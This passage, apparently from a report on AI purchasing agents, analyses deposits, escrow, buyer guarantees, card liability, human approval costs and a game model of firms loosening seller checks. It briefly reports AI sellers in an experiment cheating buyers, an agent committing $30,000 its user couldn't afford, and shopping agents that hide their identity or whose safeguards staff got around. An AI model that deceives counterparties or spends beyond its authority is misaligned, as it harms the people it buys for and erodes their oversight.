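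Results from a further test varied so much that the direction of the main finding is more reliable than its size. The researchers opened a message channel between sellers and posted news of higher fees, a price war or looming debts. Even without deposits, dishonest sales fell to between seven and ten per run, compared with 46 in the original ratings-only market. Adding deposits cut them to zero or one in the fee and debt versions, but only from about ten to eight in the price-war version. Lei and colleagues conclude that warrants work less well when competition squeezes profits. But prices were fixed, so the news of a price war did not change what sellers earned.

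Lei and colleagues report that warrants also reduced cheating in an earlier experiment with AI sellers and human buyers.

### When a deposit shuts out honest sellers

A deposit excludes a seller that can't afford both the deposit and the materials for the order. Suppose a two-person workshop has $5,000 in the bank and will be paid on delivery. Making 40 pallets costs it $3,600, which leaves $1,400, so it can't post a $1,600 deposit, however honest it is. If the manufacturer tested half of the orders instead of a quarter, it would spend another $7.50 per order but could let the workshop in with a deposit slightly above $800.

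The simulated sellers seem not to have faced this problem. Each had $18 to spend per round. If the $8 deposit had come out of that, a good product with a warrant would have used $12, so a seller could have made one per round instead of four. Lei and colleagues acknowledge that sellers benefit less if deposits come out of their working budget.

The manufacturer could instead hold back $800 of the payment for a month after delivery. The workshop would have the same reason to send strong boxes and would need no extra cash before starting work. But it would have to trust the manufacturer to pay the rest, so a small seller might prefer a neutral party to hold the money.

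### Escrow

In escrow, a third party holds the buyer's payment until the goods arrive. For a carton order, the manufacturer might pay $3,600 into escrow and release it once its dock workers have counted the pallets and tested a few boxes. If the seller never delivers, the manufacturer gets the $3,600 back, but it still loses $3,400 on rush freight and missed shipments.

Escrow with a 1% fee would cost $36. This would reduce the saving on an order that is $400 cheaper to $364, but escrow would also cut the loss from a failed order from $7,000 to $3,436. The manufacturer's break-even failure rate would rise from 5.4% to 9.6%. Payment on delivery would raise it slightly further, to 10.5%, but the seller would then risk not being paid.

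Escrow doesn't help a workshop that needs a prepayment to buy paper. Releasing part of the money early would help the workshop, but the manufacturer could lose that part. Escrow also doesn't protect the buyer if the seller chooses an escrow service it secretly owns, so the deployer should approve the service in advance and not let the agent accept a seller's suggestion.

### What eBay's guarantee did to its sellers

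eBay refunds the price and original shipping if an item doesn't arrive or doesn't match its description, and charges buyers nothing extra. Hui, Saeedi and colleagues (2016), in *Reputation and Regulations*, studied how eBay's buyer protection and its badges for reputable sellers affected the market and each other. They estimate that adding buyer protection raised total welfare, the combined benefit to the market's participants, by 2.9%.

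The gain came from sellers improving their quality and from low-quality sellers leaving the market at a higher rate. Badged sellers lost part of the price premium their badge had earned, because buyers with a guarantee had less reason to pay extra for a good record. Che, Katayama and colleagues, in *Warranty, Seller Reputation, and Buyer Experience*, found a similar pattern in eBay's car auctions, where a warranty raised a car's price, but by less if the seller had an established reputation. A guarantee can therefore partly replace the record that a new carton maker doesn't have.

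The seller often pays for the refund. In a complaint described in the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 6195491*, eBay sided with a buyer and debited the seller's account, and the seller didn't get the item back. From September 2010, eBay also required sellers to keep the number of protection claims against them low, although claims they settled promptly or won didn't count as unresolved. Some of the improvement in quality may have come from this pressure as well as from the refunds.

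A guarantee can also backfire. Cai, Jin and colleagues (2013) studied the early years of Eachnet, a Chinese equivalent of eBay, and found that stronger buyer protection led to less favourable evaluations. They argue that protection makes buyers more trusting, which attracts dishonest sellers and may encourage them to cheat more. The effect may depend on who pays for refunds. Cheating is easier when the platform covers them and lets the seller keep trading than when it charges the seller and removes repeat offenders, so a deployer should check which policy applies.

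### What a card covers when an agent buys

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* explains that US law limits what consumers owe for card payments they didn't authorise, typically to $50 on a credit card and up to $500 on a debit card. But a purchase by a consumer's own agent will usually count as authorised. For debit cards, Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* says the law presumes authorisation once the consumer has given the agent the payment details, even if the agent then does something the consumer didn't intend. Mint's *AI bots are using credit cards. Banks are racing to keep up* reports that some banks plan to tell customers that letting an agent use a card is like lending it to a relative or friend.

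Credit card holders can also dispute charges for goods that they didn't accept or that weren't delivered as agreed. The card issuer refunds them after an investigation, and the seller usually bears the loss. This protects honest buyers from fake shops, but it also lets a buyer who just dislikes the agent's choice claim there was a delivery problem. A small seller that loses too many disputes can face penalties or lose its ability to take cards.

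The carton manufacturer has much weaker rights if its agent pays by bank transfer. If a bank and a business customer have agreed on a security procedure and the bank follows it in good faith, the payment generally binds the customer even if nobody authorised it. The manufacturer then has to recover the money from the seller.

American Express has promised to go further, announcing in April 2026 that it would "in the future" protect customers from charges caused by an agent's error. *The next generation of commerce* (American Express, 2026) limits this protection to US credit cards and registered agents. The customer must have approved the instructions in advance and must first try to return the goods where possible. The protection covers the full price and other reasonable charges that the error directly caused. It may not cover an instruction such as "best" or "really nice", because nobody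 can check whether the agent followed it.

American Express's promise is meant to cover agent errors, such as ordering 400 pallets with approval to buy only 40. If the agent buys 40 pallets and the seller sends nothing, the agent made no error, and the customer has to use the ordinary dispute process. A compromised agent falls under fraud rules, according to Musat (2026) in *American Express’s ACE Developer Kit*. Musat also reports that American Express says sellers won't bear the cost when an authorised agent makes a mistake, so the card company would have to absorb it or recover it elsewhere.

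In October, American Express published a technical framework for recording a customer's instructions before the agent buys. The framework had no live integrations at that point, according to ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026), and the full terms of the protection were not yet available. A deployer shouldn't loosen its limits because of a protection it can't yet claim on.

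It isn't clear how often agents' purchases go wrong. American Express hadn't seen a rise in disputes from them, according to Infobae's *Crean un sistema para frenar compras no autorizadas por humanos* (2026). But in a story carried by Mint, some payment executives said they were seeing more returns and more fraud, including agents buying from fake shops that never deliver. Neither they nor American Express gave a rate.

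### Insurance

The manufacturer could also insure itself against failed orders. If 1% of orders fail and each failure costs $7,000, the average loss is $70 per order. An insurer that pays out 60% of its premiums in claims would charge about $117 per order. On 50 orders a year, the manufacturer would pay about $2,300 a year more in premiums than it received in claims, on average. The insurance is poor value for a company that can survive losing $7,000, but it may suit one that can't.

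Insurance doesn't make sellers more honest, and it can make the buyer less careful. A policy may also exclude purchases made by software. Wagner and Mushahwar's *Who Said ‘Buy’?* advises companies that use buying agents to review their insurance and contracts before anything goes wrong.

### What human approval costs

If an employee earning $40 an hour spends three minutes checking an order, the check costs $2. That is 8% of a $25 order but 0.04% of a $5,000 one.

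To see whether the check is worth $2, suppose that 1% of orders are bad, the approver catches half of them, and a bad order loses its full value.

| Order | Cost of approval | Share of order | Average loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 of office supplies | $2 | 8% | $0.13 |
| Five pallets at $96 ($480) | $2 | 0.4% | $2.40 |
| 40 pallets at $90 ($3,600) | $2 | 0.06% | $18.00 |
| $5,000 of equipment | $2 | 0.04% | $25.00 |

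Under these assumptions, approval pays for itself on orders above $400. For smaller ones, software can check that the purchase matches the instructions.

Approval works best when the problem is obvious to a person. CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* describes a startup founder who asked an agent to get him a speaking opportunity at Davos. The agent secured one for $30,000, which he couldn't afford. If the agent had needed his approval before committing, he could have refused in seconds. Approval helps much less against a convincing fake shop, because the person sees the same website that fooled the agent. The approval screen should show facts from other sources, such as the seller's age, the last price paid and whether the bank account is new.

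Wrongly rejected orders may cost more than staff time. Suppose the approver is nervous about unfamiliar names and rejects 5% of good orders, each of which would have saved $400. That costs the manufacturer about $20 per order, ten times the cost of the approver's three minutes. Waiting can also be expensive if an offer expires before anyone looks at it.

### Approvals given without attention

If one order in 100 is bad and the manufacturer places 50 a year, the approver will see a bad one about once every two years. After dozens of harmless requests, many people will start clicking "approve" without reading. A ten-second glance costs only 11 cents, but it gives the manufacturer no protection if it catches nothing. The manufacturer may even be worse off if it has raised its spending caps because it believes a person is checking.

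Wagner and Mushahwar warn that controls built around a human clicking "approve" may need a redesign when an agent starts the payment. One remedy is to ask for fewer approvals. Mondaq's guidance suggests pausing for unusual sellers, unusual amounts and new payment methods. If the carton agent needs approval only for a first order, a change of bank details or a price far below the usual one, the person approving has more reason to look closely.

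The manufacturer can also measure the approver's attention directly. Over a year, it could add 20 fake bad orders to the approval queue and set its payment software to block them even if the approver accepts them. If the approver catches only six, the catch rate is about 30%, and the smallest order worth a three-minute check rises from $400 to about $670.

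## Whether competition will push firms to loosen the limit

A firm that has set sensible caps, deposits and approvals may still relax them if a rival with weaker ones starts winning its customers. Whether it does depends largely on who pays when a purchase goes wrong. So far, companies that offer shopping agents to the public have let them buy from many more sellers, but most still ask a person to approve each purchase.

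### A game between two firms

Suppose two companies sell purchasing agents to small businesses. Each can be strict, so that its agent buys only from vetted sellers, or loose, so that it buys from anyone. The table gives one company's yearly profit in millions of dollars. (These figures are illustrative too.)

| Choice | Rival is strict | Rival is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 10 | 7 |
| Loose | 12 | 8 |

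A loose company takes customers from a strict one because its agent finds more goods at lower prices. Loosening raises a company's profit from 10 to 12 if its rival is strict, and from 7 to 8 if its rival is loose. The companies are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma. Each loosens whatever the other does, and both end up with 8 instead of 10 because neither has gained customers from the other and both now have to deal with fraud and complaints.

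If a loose company has to pay 3 for the harm it causes, it earns 9 against a strict rival and 5 against a loose one. A strict company still earns 10 and 7 against the same rivals, so both companies stay strict.

A smaller liability may not keep both companies strict. If the expected penalty is below 1, both still loosen the limit. Between 1 and 2, one loosens and the other stays strict, because loosening is still profitable for one company alone but not for a second that joins it. Above 2, both stay strict. The chance of having to pay matters as much as the amount. A penalty of 10 that a loose company has a 30% chance of paying is an expected penalty of 3. If victims can trace the harm to the company only half as often, the expected penalty falls to 1.5 and one company loosens.

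The companies might also stay strict without any liability if they expect to compete for years. The company that loosens first earns an extra 2 for one year, then loses 2 a year once its rival follows. If there is at least a 50% chance each year that the competition continues, the expected later losses equal or exceed the gain. But this deters loosening only if each company can see what the other is doing, and allowlists are usually private. The companies can't easily fix that with an agreement, because competitors who agree on which sellers to refuse may be breaking competition law.

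Competition can loosen limits in a real market only if customers notice the wider choice and switch because of it. The harm also has to fall on someone other than the firm, or arrive late enough for managers to ignore it. Both conditions can hold for a company that sells agents to the public. They are much less likely to hold for the carton manufacturer, which uses its agent to buy its own boxes. If it has sales of $5 million a year, saving $10,000 on cartons would let it cut prices by 0.2%, and few customers would switch for that.

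### How ChatGPT Wallet widened the choice of sellers

OpenAI's first attempt at shopping, Instant Checkout, worked only with enrolled merchants. According to OpenAI, it also asked users to confirm each step, and its payment tokens worked only for specific merchants and amounts. In June 2026, OpenAI and Visa announced a much wider arrangement. The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay* reported that agents would in principle be able to buy at any of the more than 175 million places that accept Visa.

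ChatGPT Wallet followed on 13 November. It works inside "dots", OpenAI's personal agents. The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments* and Perez, in *ChatGPT’s new Wallet lets AI agents shop and check out for you*, describe a purchase roughly like this:

1. The user adds a card once and asks the dot to buy something.
2. The dot finds the goods and prepares the order.
3. The user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a face scan, a fingerprint or a similar check. This creates a record of what the user authorised.
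4. The card network issues a token with its own card number, security code and expiry date. The charge goes to the real card, but neither the dot nor the shop sees that card's details.
5. The dot gives the shop a delivery address and contact details, and the shop handles the order and any returns.

The token in OpenAI's Wallet works in a shop's existing checkout, so the shop doesn't have to apply to OpenAI first. The main exception is sites that block AI agents, according to The Geek's *OpenAI запустила кошелёк для покупок с ИИ-агентами*. In effect, OpenAI went from allowing only approved sellers to allowing any seller that doesn't opt out. It limited the launch to adult ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the US with eligible American cards.

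OpenAI expects that users will later set a spending limit, a category of goods or a period of time instead of approving each purchase, and the dot would buy within those limits. The Paypers reports that additional safeguards would be based on biometric checks and records of what the user authorised. A carton buyer could then approve "up to $500 of packaging this month" once, and the dot would choose the seller.

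### Muse, Google and Amazon

Meta launched its own agent, Muse, in the US on 8 September 2026, two months before Wallet. Muse pays with a one-time card from Link, Stripe's digital wallet, whose purchase protections cover lost or damaged items, according to The Paypers' *Meta launches Muse AI agent with Stripe link checkout*. A separate program, Sentinel, has to approve anything Muse sends to the internet.

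Muse reached the UK in November. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) reports that shoppers must approve each purchase, even after connecting the store and saving a payment method. At some of Meta's partners, Muse can connect to the shopper's account, while at others it uses the retailer's website much as a person would.

Meta delayed the original launch of its Muse AI agent after employees found security vulnerabilities and ways around the safeguards. ChannelNews' *Meta’s New Muse AI Agent Can Send Emails, Make Payments & Shop*, citing Reuters, reports that Meta later said Muse had reached the minimum safety threshold for release but could still make mistakes. The delay suggests that Meta didn't simply rush the release, but a company that launches at its minimum threshold has little margin if the tests missed something.

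In March 2026, Google said it had simplified merchant onboarding to its Universal Commerce Protocol and that Stripe and Salesforce would add support for the standard, according to Forrester. Simpler onboarding lowers the cost of admitting a seller, but it doesn't necessarily mean Google checks sellers less carefully, since a shorter form could include the same identity check.

Amazon has gone further with sellers it doesn't host. Its Shop Direct feature lists products from other shops and links to their websites. For some of these products, an agent called Buy for Me places the order using the address and card in the customer's Amazon account. Merchants objected after the test version came out in 2025. Since March 2026, they have been able to submit their product data to Amazon themselves, and Amazon says brands can opt out.

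Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce* describes these features as Amazon's attempt to regain ground from Google. In Forrester's February survey, 71% of American online adults had searched for products on Google in the past month, and 54% on Amazon. This account is the clearest sign of competitive pressure in the record, although Forrester is inferring Amazon's motive.

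OpenAI's motive is more mixed, because it would have had good reasons to abandon its merchant list even without a rival. It announced the Visa deal three months before Muse came out, so Muse can't explain the decision to reach more sellers. Onboarding merchants one at a time had been slow, and merchants thought Instant Checkout's 4% fee was too expensive, according to Fortune (2026). Wallet initially takes no share of the sale, as Anews' *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT Wallet to enable purchases through AI agents* (2026) reports.

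### When one safeguard replaces another

Dropping a check doesn't always reduce protection. A carton buyer that stops vetting small suppliers but caps its prepayments at $500 has replaced one safeguard with another, while one that stops vetting and keeps prepaying $4,000 has only removed a safeguard. To tell the difference, the deployer has to ask which losses the old safeguard prevented and whether the new one prevents or covers them.

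| Possible loss | Instant Checkout | Wallet at launch | Wallet with preset limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief steals the card number | Token | Token | Presumably a token |
| The agent orders the wrong thing | Shopper confirms | Shopper confirms | Only orders outside the limits fail |
| The shop is fake | Shop has to apply and connect | Shopper may notice, or dispute the charge later | Shopper can dispute the charge later |

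At launch, Wallet guards against stolen cards and wrong orders about as strictly as Instant Checkout does. It is weaker against fake shops, because a shopper will probably approve a purchase from a convincing fake. The shopper then has to recover the money through the card's dispute process. Preset limits would also remove the shopper's final review of each order, so OpenAI would need a better safeguard than a spending cap to stop a dot from buying 40 pallets of the wrong box.

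Other companies already let agents buy without approval of each order, but from a narrower choice of sellers. In January 2026, Alibaba introduced a payment system in which users set conditions and the agent later pays by itself. At first, shoppers in its Qwen app could buy only from Taobao Instant Commerce, another Alibaba business. Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus can buy an item automatically when its price falls to a level the user has chosen. Muse and Wallet widened the choice of sellers but kept the requirement that users approve each order. OpenAI's plan would relax both controls together, which makes it a better test of competitive pressure than anything released so far.

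### Sellers that refuse agents

Amazon blocked Meta's AI shopper, Muse, within weeks of its launch. It complained that Meta hadn't asked permission, that Muse didn't identify itself and that it appeared to store customers' credentials, according to Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall*. Meta says Muse can use stored passwords and payment details without seeing them. Amazon also has a commercial reason to keep Muse out, since it wants shoppers to use its own agents.

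United Airlines followed on 11 November. Under its new terms, AI agents need written permission to use its website or app, and United can cancel their bookings without notice. Travel Noire's *United Airlines Bans Unauthorized AI Agents From Booking Flights* reports that this applies even if the traveller supervises the agent. United cited the risk of unintended purchases and the rule that passengers must confirm they aren't carrying explosives. But its chief executive said he also didn't want "another middleman". In CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*, the analyst Henry Harteveldt said United probably also wanted to avoid the cost of extra flight searches by bots.

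Southwest lets customers search its flights through ChatGPT and finish the purchase on its own site. Travel Noire reports that Delta has made allowances for AI-assisted bookings, but Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026) lists Delta among the companies that ban them.

Retailers also differ in how much access they give agents. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026), an agent can finish an order at QVC. Shoppers can buy Tapestry's goods through Google's AI tools, but they can't send an agent through the checkout on the company's own site. When a shopper picks a Walmart product in Google's Gemini, Walmart's own agent, Sparky, takes over the basket.

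These refusals show that competition doesn't push every firm to open up. Amazon can stay closed because shoppers come anyway. PYMNTS found that 59.7% of the most recent AI-assisted purchases in its research ended on Amazon's website. In the game, if a strict company had such loyal customers, its payoff might fall from 10 to 9.5 instead of 7 when its rival loosens, and it would then have no reason to loosen too. A carton maker with one large customer would find it much harder to turn away that customer's agent.

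But most of these blocks protect the seller, and they don't make agents' owners any more careful about whom they pay. They can even leave an agent with worse sellers to choose from, since a fake shop has no reason to block it. A deployer should also check a seller's terms before adding it to an allowlist, since an airline such as United might cancel a ticket because an agent booked it.

In August 2026, a US appeals court made it harder in one respect for websites to block AI agents. It overturned an order Amazon had won that barred the AI company Perplexity from using its shopping agent on Amazon's site. The court reasoned that the customer, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers, so a federal anti-hacking law probably didn't apply, according to Mondaq's *Who's Really At The Keyboard?* (2026). Amazon can still enforce its terms of service and pursue other claims.

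Card networks have taken a middle course by asking agents to prove who they are. Mastercard's *Developer Playbook on Preparing for Agentic Commerce* describes a registry of certified agents. Shops can check an agent's digital signature against the registry before accepting an order, instead of vetting each agent themselves. This should let honest agents into more shops, but it also makes them easier to block. The National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* explains that Perplexity chose not to send the standard signal that would have identified its agent to Amazon. If identified agents keep getting blocked while disguised ones get through, firms that disguise their agents will have a competitive advantage.

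### What happened to lending and vehicle inspections

Banks face a similar choice when they decide whom to lend to. Dell'Ariccia, Igan and Laeven (2012), in *Credit Booms and Lending Standards*, studied more than 50 million American mortgage applications from the years before the 2008 financial crisis. They measured lenders' strictness by the share of applications refused, taking local economic conditions into account.

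Lending standards fell more in areas where credit and house prices grew faster. When large new lenders entered an area, existing lenders refused fewer applicants. Standards also fell more where lenders sold a larger share of their mortgages to investors, who then bore most of the losses. This fits the game, in which firms loosen when a rival arrives and others bear the losses. However, some new lenders probably chose areas where they expected lending to become easier anyway, so the effect of competition alone may be smaller than it looks.

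*Lending Booms and Lending Standards* (Dell'Ariccia and Marquez, 2006), an earlier model, explains why loosening may come in waves. A bank that lends to anyone attracts the applicants other banks have refused. The same would happen to a company that opened its agents to unvetted sellers. Suppose there are 100 carton makers, ten of them frauds, and the strict companies have already accepted 70 honest ones. A third of the remaining 30 are frauds. If 200 new makers enter the market, also with one fraud in ten, the share of frauds among the 230 available makers falls to 13%. Loosening is then much safer, so several companies may do it at once. If AI makes fake shops cheap to set up, though, the newcomers could include a higher share of frauds than the makers already there.

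In the same model, lower standards can increase the total benefit from lending while also making a banking crisis more likely. The benefit rises because more of the honest borrowers get loans, just as more of the honest carton makers would get orders under a looser limit.

In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) studied a market where customers wanted weak checks, using 28 million vehicle emissions tests from more than 11,000 inspection stations in New York State. Drivers choose where to have their cars tested, and many will prefer a station that passes them. The state limits the price of a test, so stations can't compete freely on price.

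Stations with more competitors nearby passed considerably more cars. They were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed, which gave them a reason to be lenient. Newly opened stations seemed to use leniency to win business. These are correlations, and stations in crowded areas may differ in other ways. But the loss of customers supports the view that stations were responding to competition, because a driver with ten other stations nearby can easily leave a strict one.

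The inspection study gives a reason for caution about outside auditors. If sellers pay a vetting company for a badge and can choose among ten, they will tend to choose one that approves them. The manufacturer should prefer a vetting company that buyers pay, and occasionally recheck some of its results.

### Why deployers have more reason to be careful

A rival's looser rules give the carton manufacturer little reason to accept a supplier that it expects to lose money on, because it bears the loss itself. If an unvetted seller keeps a prepayment and the goods miss their shipment, the manufacturer loses $7,000 and can't sell the bad order to anyone, as a mortgage lender could sell a bad loan. An emissions testing station that passes a dirty car also escapes most of the harm, since other people breathe most of the exhaust.

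The risk of losses is less likely to stop firms from loosening the limit when those losses are rare. Suppose dropping vetting saves a manufacturer $10,000 a year but exposes it to a 20% chance each year of a $60,000 fraud. On average, it loses $2,000 a year by dropping vetting. But the chance of two years without a fraud is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. If 20 competing manufacturers drop vetting, about 13 will be $20,000 ahead after two years. Their decision will look like a good one, and the strict firms may copy it, only because the fraud hasn't happened yet.

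The person who sets the limit may also not be the one who bears the loss, as with a purchasing manager whose bonus depends on quoted prices. Similarly, when Meta or OpenAI lets an agent visit more shops, the shopper who deploys the agent bears any loss that a seller, a card company or a guarantee doesn't repay. The comparison with banks and inspection stations therefore fits companies that provide agents much better than firms that use agents to buy for themselves.

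### What could slow the loosening

Liability is the most direct deterrent to loosening the limit, but only if it falls on whoever set the limit. *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (Axios, 2026) reports that Visa handles fraud detection, refunds and chargebacks (the reversal of disputed payments) under the June deal. This protects shoppers, but OpenAI may bear little of the cost if its agents visit too many fake shops. Visa has a stronger reason to care, and it can impose conditions because agents need its tokens. Certification is one such condition, and a fee that rises with an agent's dispute rate would be another. The fee would shift the cost to the company that can reduce it.

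Victims also have to find out who was behind the agent. Arbel and colleagues argue that the law must tie every agent's action to a person, much as banks have to identify their customers. They expect that voluntary schemes won't be enough. In the game, doubling the chance of tracing a loose company from 15% to 30% changes the result as much as doubling the penalty.

Insurers can charge a firm now for the risk of later losses. If looser rules add $3,000 a year to a manufacturer's expected losses and its insurer pays out 60% of premiums in claims, the annual premium should rise by $5,000, so the manager sees a cost before any fraud occurs. But an insurer needs to know how often agents' purchases fail, and good public figures don't seem to exist. An insurer that doesn't ask about allowlists may also win customers from one that does.

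A regulator could require both companies in the game to vet sellers. Each would then earn 10 instead of 8, so companies may support a common rule that neither would follow alone. The rule would still need enforcement, since New York's stations passed cars that should have failed even though this was illegal. A regulator could send fake carton makers to apply to each platform and publish how many got in. It would also have to keep vetting requirements low enough for small sellers to meet.

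Customers' distrust has slowed the use of agents so far. *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* (Sataua, 2026) reports that most consumers say they don't trust AI enough to let it spend their money. Engadget's *United is restricting AI agents from booking flights* reports that Uber handled 320 million trips and deliveries in the week of Halloween, and that AI agents accounted for only 500 meal orders and four rides, or fewer than two in a million. But Muse has more than 10 million users, and Perez reports that shopping is one of their main activities, so distrust may not last.

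Shoppers' distrust also gives firms more reason to keep some safeguards than others. Shoppers see the approval screen with every purchase and would notice if it vanished, but they can't see whether anyone checked the seller. That may be why OpenAI widened the choice of sellers first and kept the approval. If so, firms will introduce preset limits once people trust their agents, whether or not anyone has improved the checks on sellers.

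### Signs that a firm is loosening under pressure

A firm can have good reasons to loosen a limit: its agent may have become better at spotting fraud, or 300 small orders may have arrived without trouble. The people who approve the change should be able to show that evidence. The signs below suggest that they can't do so.

| Sign | What to check | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptions never expire | How many "temporary" sellers are still active after their end date | Staff finished the vetting but didn't update the record |
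| Caps rise without loss data | Whether the request cites the firm's own failed orders or a rival's limits | Prices rose, so the old cap buys less |
| Staff skip vetting steps at quarter end | Dates of incomplete checks | More sellers applied then |
| Checks move from before payment to after | How much money the firm can lose before the check | The firm now pays on delivery |
| Savings appear in reports but losses don't | Whether the same report includes refunds, rush freight and bad boxes | Finance records losses elsewhere |
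| The agent stops identifying itself | Changes to its web settings | A software update broke the signature |

The first sign is easy to test by checking whether emergency approvals outlast their end dates. Suppose the manufacturer let in 12 carton makers this year under an emergency rule that approves each for 30 days. If nine can still receive orders three months later, the rule has become a way around the allowlist. The payment software should block each carton maker automatically on its end date, so that someone has to decide to keep it.

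Raising a cap takes more evidence than people tend to expect. Twenty successful trial orders may persuade a manager to raise a seller's cap from $500 to $2,500, but a fairly unreliable seller can complete twenty orders successfully by luck. A request for a higher cap should state how many orders the firm has observed, how large they were and how much it lost on the ones that failed.

The manufacturer can detect quarter-end shortcuts by checking the dates of skipped vetting steps. The last two weeks make up about 15% of a 13-week quarter, so if staff skipped 20 steps in a year, about three should fall in those weeks by chance. If 12 do, or 60%, chance is a very poor explanation. The manufacturer should still compare this with how many sellers it approved in the same weeks. If 60% of the approvals also happened then, staff were skipping steps at the same rate all year, and the problem isn't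 specific to quarter-end.

The reason written on a request to loosen the limit may be the most useful evidence. "Our competitor's agent can buy from anyone" describes a threat to sales but doesn't help the approver judge the risk. If the manufacturer still wants to respond, it can loosen the limit for three months, decide in advance how large a loss would end the trial, and have the software restore the old limit unless someone presents the results.
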